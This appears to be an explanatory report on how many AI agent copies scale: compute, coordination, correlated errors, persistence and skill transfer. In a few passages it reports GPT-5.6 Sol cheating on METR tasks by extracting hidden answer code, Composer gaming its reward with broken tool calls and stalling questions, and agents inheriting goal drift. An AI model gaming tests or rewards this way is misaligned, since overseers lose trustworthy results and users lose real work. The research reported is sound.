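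In practice, speed costs extra. A chip is most efficient when it serves many requests each time it reads the model's weights from memory. Serving fewer at once makes each request faster but wastes capacity. At the rates for OpenAI's fast mode, a budget that pays for 100 ordinary instances would pay for as few as 25 fast ones, because each fast instance writes tokens up to twice as fast and each token costs twice as much. A developer would probably reserve fast instances for work that has to happen in sequence and use slower, cheaper ones for work that divides easily.

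### Chips, memory and power in 2026

Memory often limits how many copies a chip can run before computing power does. All the instances on a chip can share one copy of the weights, but each must also store intermediate results for its own context to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Coding agents routinely have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis, so a chip may have no memory left for another agent even when it has computing power to spare. Partly for such reasons, Epoch AI assumes that chips running models achieve only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed.

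The supply of fast memory also limits how many chips the industry can make, which is why Li and Bye base their estimate on expected memory shipments. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and over 90% of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Better-designed hardware can make up for some of the shortage. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li includes memory and communication between chips in the measure of capacity, and finds that the ability to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

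The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but new chips take time to arrive and demand still exceeds supply. A developer that completed an AGI tomorrow could outbid other customers for existing chips, but it would soon exhaust that supply. If OpenAI had rented every working AI chip in the world at the end of 2025, it would have had only seven to nine times as much computing power as it already used. Further growth would have had to come from new chips or more efficient software.

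Electricity sets a looser limit on the number of instances. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power. At that rate, Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would need about 75 watts each. A hundred million of them would need 7.5 gigawatts, about four times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. The figure per worker is as uncertain as the number of workers, and at the low end of Epoch AI's range for that number, each would need 1.3 kilowatts. Building power plants and data centres takes time, but Ord points out that developers can spread running instances over many sites more easily than they can split up a training run, so they don't need a single large power supply.

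Developers also need enough paid work for the instances. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the computing power in their forecast served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster than that, developers will have to cut prices or leave some chips idle.

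## How well many copies work together

A thousand instances answering unrelated customer queries do a thousand times the work of one, because each can work independently. But if a thousand instances write one program together, they have to divide the work, avoid repeating each other, fit the pieces together and catch mistakes. The time and computing power this takes are the project's coordination overhead.

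### A thousand agents on one program

In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers tested teams of up to 1,024 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each team had six hours to write a new program that behaved the same way as a finished one, which the agents could run but whose code they could not read. The score was the share of hidden tests that the new program passed. The five target programs, which included the video converter FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc, were the hardest of 200 in a benchmark called ProgramBench. No agent was in charge. Each one announced which piece it would build, built it, compared its behaviour with the original and merged it into the shared code.

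The mean pass rate on the five programs rose from 19.3% for one agent to 20.7% for 8, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. On pandoc, the only program that 1,024 agents attempted, the pass rate rose from 33.9% for one agent to 50.9% for 128 and 55.1% for 1,024.

The researchers did not hold total computing power fixed. Although they started the agents one by one, 128 agents had about 700 agent-hours and 1,024 had about 4,800, compared with six for the single agent. On pandoc, the 1,024 agents had 800 times as much working time as the single agent and 1.6 times its pass rate.

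The 1,024 agents may have done more than 1.6 times the work, because a score of 33.9% can't even triple before it reaches 100%, and the remaining tests are probably harder. The time a team needs to reach a given score is a better measure. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and 8 agents by the 90-minute check, while the single agent had not reached 30% after two hours. The 128-agent team was therefore about three times as fast as the 8-agent team with 16 times as many agents, although fewer than half of the 128 had started by the half-hour check.

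Smaller teams lose less of the possible speedup. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that long optimisation projects finished 6.6 to 7.3 times faster with 15 workers than with one, nearly half the 15-fold speedup that a perfect division of the work would give.

### What a team adds at equal cost

More agents usually means more computing power, so a fair test of teamwork has to hold computing power fixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which tested 260 combinations of nine models, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. They gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to keep computing power equal. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but the results varied widely. Teams with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis,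 while teams whose agents worked separately scored 70% lower on planning tasks in the game Minecraft.

A financial question is easy to divide among agents. One can look into regulatory news, another into company filings and a third into operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft is harder to divide, because an agent has to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the item, in that order. The teams working on Minecraft tasks invented subtasks so that everyone had something to do, such as checking an inventory that all of them could already see, and then used up their budget on messages about those subtasks.

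Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. When it succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. Microsoft's single agent was well below that level. A more capable agent should therefore gain less from teammates on any given task, though it can also take on harder tasks, where teammates may help again.

Errors spread further in teams without central checking, which amplified them 17.2 times by Kim and colleagues' measure, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked contributions. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The unchecked teams failed 63% of tasks on average, compared with 54% for the centrally checked teams and 53% for the single agents. The unchecked teams were also at an artificial disadvantage, because the last step joined their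 outputs together without comparing them.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams hit a hard ceiling beyond three or four agents. The number of reasoning turns grew with roughly the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. But each team had only about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, and no team had more than nine agents. Microsoft's agents each had hours to work, and their results were still improving as teams reached a thousand members. The ceiling therefore seems to apply only to teams with small fixed budgets.

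*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company General Reasoning, separates the effects of extra computation from those of communication. The researchers trained a model to work in teams, in which a chief-executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents have the same weights, and training rewarded them for the team's joint result. The researchers compared the team with eight agents that never communicated, whose answers were all read by another instance of the model, which chose one. Over 14 benchmarks, the team was ahead by less than one percentage point on average. They also made a single agent keep thinking until it had written as many tokens as the team. On the benchmarks where the team beat an ordinary single agent, this longer thinking produced about four fifths of the team's gain.

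Communication between agents helped on some kinds of work and hurt on others. The silent agents scored 7.8 points higher than the team on a web-search benchmark, where one successful attempt out of eight is enough if the selector can recognise it. The team scored 11.8 points higher on a set of professional tasks, where the work has to be divided or combined. A team of eight specialists did worse than a single agent on one benchmark of command-line tasks.

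The team's clearest advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the long-thinking agent's time and a little over half the silent agents' time. On difficult proof problems, it averaged 48 minutes, compared with 132 for the long-thinking agent. On this evidence, adding copies speeds up the work more than it improves the answers. The speedup still matters a great deal for projects that would take a single instance years.

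### The cost of communication

Zarov and colleagues also offer a simple model of coordination overhead. Suppose that each line of communication takes a fraction c of an agent's time. In a team of n agents where everyone talks to everyone, each agent has n − 1 lines, so the share of time lost is

all connected: c(n − 1)

In a reporting tree, agents talk only to their manager and to those who report to them. The whole team then has just n − 1 lines. Each line takes time from the two agents it connects, so the average share lost is

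reporting tree: 2c(n − 1) / n

If c is 1%, 100 fully connected agents spend 99% of their time communicating and together do one agent's worth of work. In a reporting tree, they spend just under 2% of it that way. The table shows how many agents' worth of working time is left.

| Agents | All connected, c = 1% | Reporting tree, c = 1% | Reporting tree, c = 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
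| 50 | 25.5 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 68.3 |

A fully connected team does the most work at about 50 members, and each agent added after that reduces the total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) makes a similar point by counting the possible pairs among n agents, which number n(n − 1)/2. A hundred agents can form 4,950 pairs, but a tree connects them with 99 links.

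The table includes the last column because setting c at 1% is only an illustration. In Zarov and colleagues' long projects, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. The tree formula fits these measurements well if c is about 16%, while the all-connected formula fits badly. At 16%, a tree of 100 agents would lose nearly a third of its time, compared with 2% when c is 1%. This extrapolates far beyond teams of nine, but the share lost in a tree can never exceed 2c, so even a very large tree would keep about two thirds of its working time.

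A manager can be overloaded even when the average agent spends little time communicating. If 99 agents all reported to one manager, it would spend 99% of its time on them even if each line of communication took only 1%. If each line took 16%, no agent could handle more than six, one to its manager and five to its reports. A large hierarchy would then need many layers, and each layer delays messages and may lose details.

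Software agents can avoid part of this problem. Every agent in the Avalon teams could read any other agent's complete working record, which takes the reader's time but not the other agent's. Specialists read their lead engineer's record 15 times as often as another colleague's. The lead spent 6.5% of its actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists, and did twice as much of the building. A human manager at the centre of a team is seldom that free of interruptions.

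Even when specialists have time to work, their output may not grow in proportion to their number. The lines of code that the teams wrote grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. They wrote nearly 4 times as much on open-ended projects and 1.9 times as much on projects with a fixed specification. Lines of code are a crude measure of output. Cutting communication to the minimum would not necessarily have raised output, since teams that hardly communicated scored below average, as did those that communicated most. Small teams did best when they spent 5–15% of their working time communicating, and larger teams did best at 15–20%.

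Identical agents probably need to communicate somewhat just to avoid duplicating work, since instances with the same information tend to make the same choices. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents that built the same feature from the same starting point, then collided again on the next feature even though one had posted a note claiming it. In another run of the same system, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens. The agents then kept declaring their solutions optimal until the run had used a billion tokens, and they took no action in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions. Zhang and colleagues got better results by having one agent assign a separate experiment to each worker. That agent used less than 0.6% of the tokens, so preventing duplication can take very few tokens.

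### Mistakes that copies share

Committees work best when their members make different mistakes. If nine people each judge correctly 68% of the time and err independently, a unanimous verdict is almost certain to be right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. If the models' errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time, but they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel.

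Kohli measures the damage with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With φ at 0.39, nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. A thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, so people share errors too, though less than the models did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen.

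These nine judges were different models, and copies of one model should make more similar errors because they have the same weights. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another. Two closely related versions of Meta's Llama did so 97% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may not lessen as models improve.

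*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is more directly relevant to copies because it measures how consistently a model answers when asked the same question repeatedly. On difficult science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude got wrong, consistency averaged about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude, where 1 means that every run gives the same answer. The sample was only 46 questions, but the result suggests that a vote among copies would often have produced the same wrong answer.

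Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that if every model fails, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. All 67 models in that study failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

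Shared errors weaken review as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that an author model and a reviewer model each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If ρ is 0.36, the correlation between models of the same family when the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, 4.2% get past both. The reviewer then misses 42% of the author's mistakes, compared with 10% if the errors are independent and all of them if ρ is 1.

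A reviewer from another developer may not help much, and its accuracy can matter more than how different it is from the model it reviews. The correlation between errors fell to 0.26 across model families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and there was no improvement when the verdicts were read a different way.

This matters most when the only check on an answer is other models' opinions. If a computer can test each answer, only one copy needs to succeed. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include at least one success. But if the model lacks some necessary idea, every attempt may fail, as with the tasks that GPT-5 never completed in METR's tests.

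### Different roles from the same weights

In the voting studies, every model was given the same question, but identical agents on a working team see different files, run different tests and build up different records, which can make them behave quite differently.

In the Microsoft study, every agent received the same instructions apart from its identification number. Under these instructions, all agents were equals and each was to merge its own work. In a team of 8, the agents agreed on how their parts of a program should connect, then built them separately. In a team of 128, they chose reviewers who had worked on similar code and later went back to the same ones. In a team of 1,024, several agents specialized in merging other agents' work, although the instructions didn't assign that role. Agents with experience in one area also took over when another agent's attempt failed.

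Something similar emerged through training in the Avalon teams, although there the chief-executive agent gives each specialist a job title. Lead engineers rose from about 1% of the agents hired for software projects to 11%, and the share of projects with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Zarov and colleagues also cite an Anthropic test in which a hundred agents with only messaging tools formed two tiers for a mathematical task, with about a dozen leading the rest. On a different task, agents running the same model kept a flat structure.

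Review between identical agents can also work. While rebuilding the programming language PHP, several of Microsoft's agents approved a contribution before another found a case where it failed, and the author then fixed it. An Avalon critic disproved a claim in another agent's proof with a counterexample. Both reviewers had concrete evidence, which a simple vote does not require. This kind of review is less exposed to shared errors, though it will still miss a flaw that no copy tests for.

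How much the roles contributed is less clear, because Zhan and colleagues did not run a comparison in which agents could not specialise. The roles may have caused the higher scores or merely accompanied them. Assigning a role also does not give an agent knowledge that its weights lack. An AI reviewer and an AI integrator differ only in what they have seen since they started, whereas a hospital's surgeon and lawyer have had different educations.

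Sharing weights does not guarantee co-operation, contrary to Bostrom's picture of a copy clan free of quarrels. Zarov and colleagues had instances of their model play a stag hunt, in which each of eight players can take a small certain reward or join a hunt that offers a larger one but fails unless six take part. The share who joined the hunt fell from 98% early in training to 56% by the end, and those who declined often reasoned that they couldn't rely on the others. In another game, players could keep tokens or give them to a common fund. Contributions fell from 81% to 31% partway through training and recovered to only about half. When players could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%.

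## Persistence: running without rest, turnover or loss of memory

Microsoft's teams of agents had six hours to write a program, but many projects in companies and laboratories take years, and an AGI would need persistence to complete one. Persistence involves four separate abilities: working round the clock, surviving hardware failure, remembering over long periods and keeping to one purpose. An AI system can work nonstop and recover from backups because it is software. Developers have to engineer long-term memory and a steady purpose, and so far they have only partly succeeded.

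### Working hours and backups

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them, so an instance that never stops works as many hours as about 4.9 employees. It would finish one employee's yearly work in 75 days at the same pace, or in 7.5 days if it also thought ten times faster.

An employer can get the same cover by hiring about five people to work in shifts, as hospitals do. But shift workers have to brief each other at every handover, and they get tired or bored. Sotala notes that an AGI's designers might never need to build boredom into it. The advantage in hours is still limited, because the ratio cannot rise above 4.9, and it falls whenever the instance has to wait for people who keep office hours.

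An instance's weights and saved context are files, so an operator can back them up. If a chip fails, the operator can load both onto another chip and lose only the work done since the last save. With a save every ten minutes, the average loss is five minutes. Zhang and colleagues also used saved states to test how much individual components of their system contributed. They restarted a research project several times from the same point, each time without one component.

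A backup also preserves an agent's faults. In the billion-token run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the software restarted stalled agents by reopening their old conversations, in which they had already decided to stop. They largely repeated that decision.

### Memory beyond the context window

An instance's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it remembers only what is in its context, which has a maximum length called the context window. At 50 tokens a second, an instance writes 4.3 million tokens a day and would fill a one-million-token window in under six hours, even if it read nothing. Agents that work for longer rely on summaries, notes and shared stores.

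When a context is nearly full, the software that runs the agent usually replaces the older part with a summary written by the model, a step called compaction. The summary leaves out details that seemed unimportant at the time, and the next summary starts from this one. If each summary kept 90% of the details that would matter later, about 35% would remain after ten summaries.

Notes in a file survive compaction word for word, but they help only if an agent opens the right one at the right time. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that went back to an old experimental note and used it to add a missing feature to a later version of its program. Notes also tend to record the agent's conclusions but leave out the doubts and dead ends that came before them.

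In Zhang and colleagues' own system, the agents rely on a shared store and keep no conversation from one session to the next. Separate software records every candidate solution with its measured result, then writes a short briefing for each new session. The briefing for the agent that assigns work separates ideas that ran properly but did not help from attempts that crashed, so that the agent does not treat a crash as evidence against an idea. The workers see only their assignment, their own saved version and feedback on their last attempt. They lose the discussion behind the assignment and anything else the record was not designed to hold.

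This enforced forgetting improved the results. On a task of speeding up a small program for a specialised chip, the system matched its best rival's final result with 84% to 93% fewer tokens. When the researchers removed the barriers that kept each worker's context separate, the resulting program was only 5 to 11 processor cycles slower over runs of 100 million tokens, but 224 cycles slower over a full run of a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who compared long coding sessions with repeated independent attempts. The long sessions improved faster at first but later fell behind, so several short sessions can do better than one long session on the same budget.

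Zhang and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once per method, and every task had an automatic score that showed which results were worth keeping. A scientist choosing a field or an adviser to a government has no such score, so it would be much harder for software doing that work to select what to pass on to the next session. In systems of this kind, the files last, but the instances that read them are replaced, much as staff are.

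### How long a task models can finish

METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure of whether a model can complete long tasks. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to complete it, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can run alone. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program without seeing its code in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. METR and Epoch AI believe this would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. METR also counts a task as long only if its parts depend on each other. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore still count as one-hour tasks, while debugging a complex system can be a long task because each new problem makes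 sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

| Model | Period | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts |
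| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About one human work week |

The longer estimates are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took people 16 hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

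METR (2026) gives three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of the three robust.

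*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a task set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. If that growth continued, in about 20 months AI could finish tasks that take a person a full working year, but only about half the time.

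Models do worse on work that a computer cannot check. In the same update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

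*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At an 80% success rate, rather than 50%, the horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR figures from a general capability index and some of the tasks staff gave agents may have been impossible. Still, such errors would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Year-long projects seldom have the clear instructions and definite test of success that METR's tasks have.

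### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because there are more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, then over n steps

chance of success = p^n

With 99% reliability per step, the agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, and its chance of success falls below 50% after 69 steps. On the same assumptions, the tasks that a model completes 99% of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. A model that completes 40-hour tasks half the time could then complete tasks of only about 35 minutes with 99% reliability.

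Checking can change this calculation a great deal. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, that a check catches a fraction c of the mistakes, and that the agent tries again once after each mistake it catches. If the second attempt fails with probability r, then

chance that a step fails = e(1 − c) + ecr

The table shows the chance of success when e and r are both 1%.

| Mistakes caught | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
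|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 34% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

A good check can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in the agent's skill. This would help explain why models do so well at programming, where an agent can run its program after every change. Real tasks can also be more forgiving than the formula implies, because an agent may notice a mistake ten steps later and still repair it. Much of the growth in time horizons up to early 2025 came from models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

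But the table's figures hold only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent that misunderstood a step may well misunderstand it again, just as copies of a model tend to share errors. With a check that catches 90% of mistakes, the chance of completing 100 steps drops from 90% to 58% if half of the second attempts fail. Retrying also doesn't help once an agent has sent a payment or deleted the only copy of the data.

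People at OpenAI still step in on many of AI agents' longer tasks, and the agents rarely do high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### Holding to one purpose

An agent can also do every step competently but depart from its assigned goal over a long run, which researchers call "goal drift". *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested for this in a simulation where agents traded stocks for a fictional hedge fund and were told to maximise its profits. Recent models largely kept to this goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the same models started from a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

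A likely explanation is that an agent's assigned purpose, like its memory, is text in its context, so a long record of actions that served another aim can compete with the instruction. If so, the records that let an agent remember a project can also lead it away from the project's goal. Zhang and colleagues' system gives every new session the original task description, which might prevent this, but they measured the agents' progress and did not test for drift.

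GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a different failure from losing track of a task over a long run, because the model could aim for a high score from the start. An agent that consistently pursued its score for a year would be very persistent, but of little use to whoever wanted the work done.

With fixed weights, an operator could load the same file in ten years and get a system with the same dispositions, whereas a person's interests and loyalties change with age. Further training removes this guarantee. Sotala warns that a mind that changes its own motivation may become worse at pursuing its original goals, or may falsely convince itself that it has achieved them. The possible safeguards are a formal proof that the change leaves the goals intact, or long tests on modified copies. A developer who retrains a model to improve its skills has much the same problem, since the training may also change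 what the model tends to pursue.

### Dependence on an owner

Even an agent with perfect memory and a steady purpose keeps working only while someone pays for its chips and prefers it to a newer model. The cost should matter less if computing keeps getting cheaper as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

The same progress gives owners better models to switch to. When METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A withdrawn model does no work unless its developer has kept the weights and runs it again. Its replacement can continue the project from the old model's files, but it has different weights and may interpret the same notes differently. It may also adopt any drift in those files, as the stronger models did in the hedge-fund simulation.

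## Transferability: copying skill and sharing what has been learned

A surgeon who has mastered an operation can pass it on only slowly, through demonstrations and years of supervised practice. Part of the skill is tacit, meaning the surgeon can't put it into words, so each trainee has to rediscover that part or do without it. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, suggests that top achievers in many fields are getting older because it now takes longer to learn what is already known.

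A model's skill, tacit or not, is stored as numbers in its weights and context. AI systems can therefore pass on what they know in four ways: copying the weights, copying a memory state, pooling the training updates of many instances, and training one model on another's outputs (distillation).

### Hinton's argument

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference between people and machines to how closely their knowledge depends on their hardware. In 2022 he introduced the term "mortal computation" for learning that exploits the quirks of one particular device. The learned values are useless on any other device, so the computation "dies with the hardware", as *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him. Brains work this way, so even a complete list of one person's neural connections would be no use in another person's head, where the neurons are different.

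Digital computers need more energy and very precise manufacturing, but the same weights run identically on many machines. Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that a mortal system can pass on knowledge only by getting a younger one to mimic its outputs, which is slow, whereas thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and average their weight changes. In a 2025 lecture, summarised in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he put the advantage at "millions of times".

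That figure is plausible for the amount of data moved. A person who talked during every working hour for a year would produce about 16 million words, or 100 megabytes of text. One update to a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes, which a fast data-centre link can send in a few minutes. But this compares only the amount of data, and a two-terabyte update may teach a model very little.

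### Copying weights or a memory state

An operator can send a two-terabyte file of weights to another computer in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. An instance started from the copy has every skill the model learned in training, and nobody has to understand a skill to copy it. Patel imagines a company copying the AI equivalent of its best engineer, or a whole team that has worked well together, with their judgement intact. He is only 25% sure that his overall picture of such firms is roughly right.

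Developers can also copy a single skill, much like the "skill modules" that Sotala imagined minds sharing. They train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leave the model's main weights unchanged. An adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer. But it works only with the model it was trained with, and it handles small changes in skill better than large ones.

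Copying an instance's memory state along with the weights passes on what it has learned on the job, but doesn't combine that with what other instances have learned. Suppose one instance has spent a month with customers in Brazil and another has spent it with customers in Japan. Loading the first one's state into the second would replace what the second had learned. The operator could give a third instance notes from both, but notes lose details. However, a model with different weights can read notes, which it can't do with saved internal states.

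Patel expects AI systems to exchange "latent representations", the internal numbers that a model computes between reading and writing, instead of written notes. He predicts that copies that do this will almost never misunderstand each other. But he also suggests, as Lawrence does, that having to put a thought into words may force a mind to compress it into something useful.

### Pooling what many instances learn

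Pooling can combine the lessons from Brazil and Japan. Each instance starts with the same weights, works on its own data and computes how its weights should change to improve its results. The developer then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy:

new weights = old weights + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here n is the number of instances and d₁ is the change computed from the first instance's experience. The method needs fast links and instances with the same or nearly the same weights. In two models trained from different random starting points, weights at the same position usually have different functions, so averaging them would damage both models.

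Averaging also weakens rare lessons. If only one instance in a thousand meets an unusual kind of fraud, its change gets a thousandth of the weight in the average. A developer can compensate by storing the case and training on it repeatedly. *CLaaS* (2026), a system for updating models while they are in use, stores past experience for reuse in this way.

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, already trains its model, Composer, on pooled experience from public use. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns the users' reactions into a reward signal. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. The full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%,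 and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

These modest gains took an enormous amount of experience, whereas a human apprentice can learn from a single correction. Jackson and colleagues explain that the signal is noisy and that each update needs a large batch of data.

The reward signal can also reinforce bad habits. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Discarded sessions carried no penalty for failing, so the model learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor changed the reward to correct both habits.

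### Learning from another model's outputs

Of the four routes, distillation is the most like human teaching, and it works between models of different sizes and designs. A "teacher" model answers a large number of prompts, and the developer adjusts a "student" model's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. The developer can train the student on the text of the teacher's answers or, if they are available, on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information because they also show which other tokens were likely.

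A student that only imitates finished answers can go wrong when it works alone. A good teacher rarely makes certain mistakes, so its answers may never show how to recover from them. Once the student makes such a mistake, it is in a situation its training did not cover and is more likely to make another.

Genewein and colleagues warn that records of someone else's decisions can also mislead. Suppose a doctor gives a strong drug only to patients who look very ill, but the records don't mention how they looked. A model trained on the records might wrongly infer that the drug makes people worse, an error it could correct if it chose who received the drug.

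One remedy for the first problem is to have the student do the work while the teacher corrects it at every step. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, using one model in both roles. The teacher saw the question and an expert's worked example. The student saw only the question and wrote its own answer, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model was right 42% of the time without examples and 100% with them, so the student had something to learn from the teacher.

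Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model three skills in turn: answering science questions, using software tools and reasoning about medicine. It learned each one without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary training on the experts' answers, the model got worse at each skill as soon as it began learning the next.

### Why most deployed models do not learn from their work

Most developers fix a model's weights when they release it, so users' corrections do not change them. They do this partly to prevent misuse. Transformer points out that if every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model to be racist. Developers also want to avoid "catastrophic forgetting", in which training a model on something new destroys something it learned earlier. This can happen because the same weights store many pieces of information.

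O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how much small models forget as they learn new facts. They taught the models twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. After learning the twentieth fact, a model trained on bare repetitions of each fact correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. A model trained on 24 varied examples of each fact answered 46% correctly.

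The teaching method used for the later facts mattered much more than the one used for the earlier facts. The model correctly answered about 8% of questions about an earlier fact after learning ten more by repetition, compared with about 46% after learning ten more from varied examples. Using varied examples therefore helps protect old knowledge, but more than half of the answers were still wrong after only twenty facts, and a person learns far more than that in the first month of a job. The original model did much better when the fact was written in its prompt, scoring 91% under more lenient marking, which helps explain why developers rely on notes.

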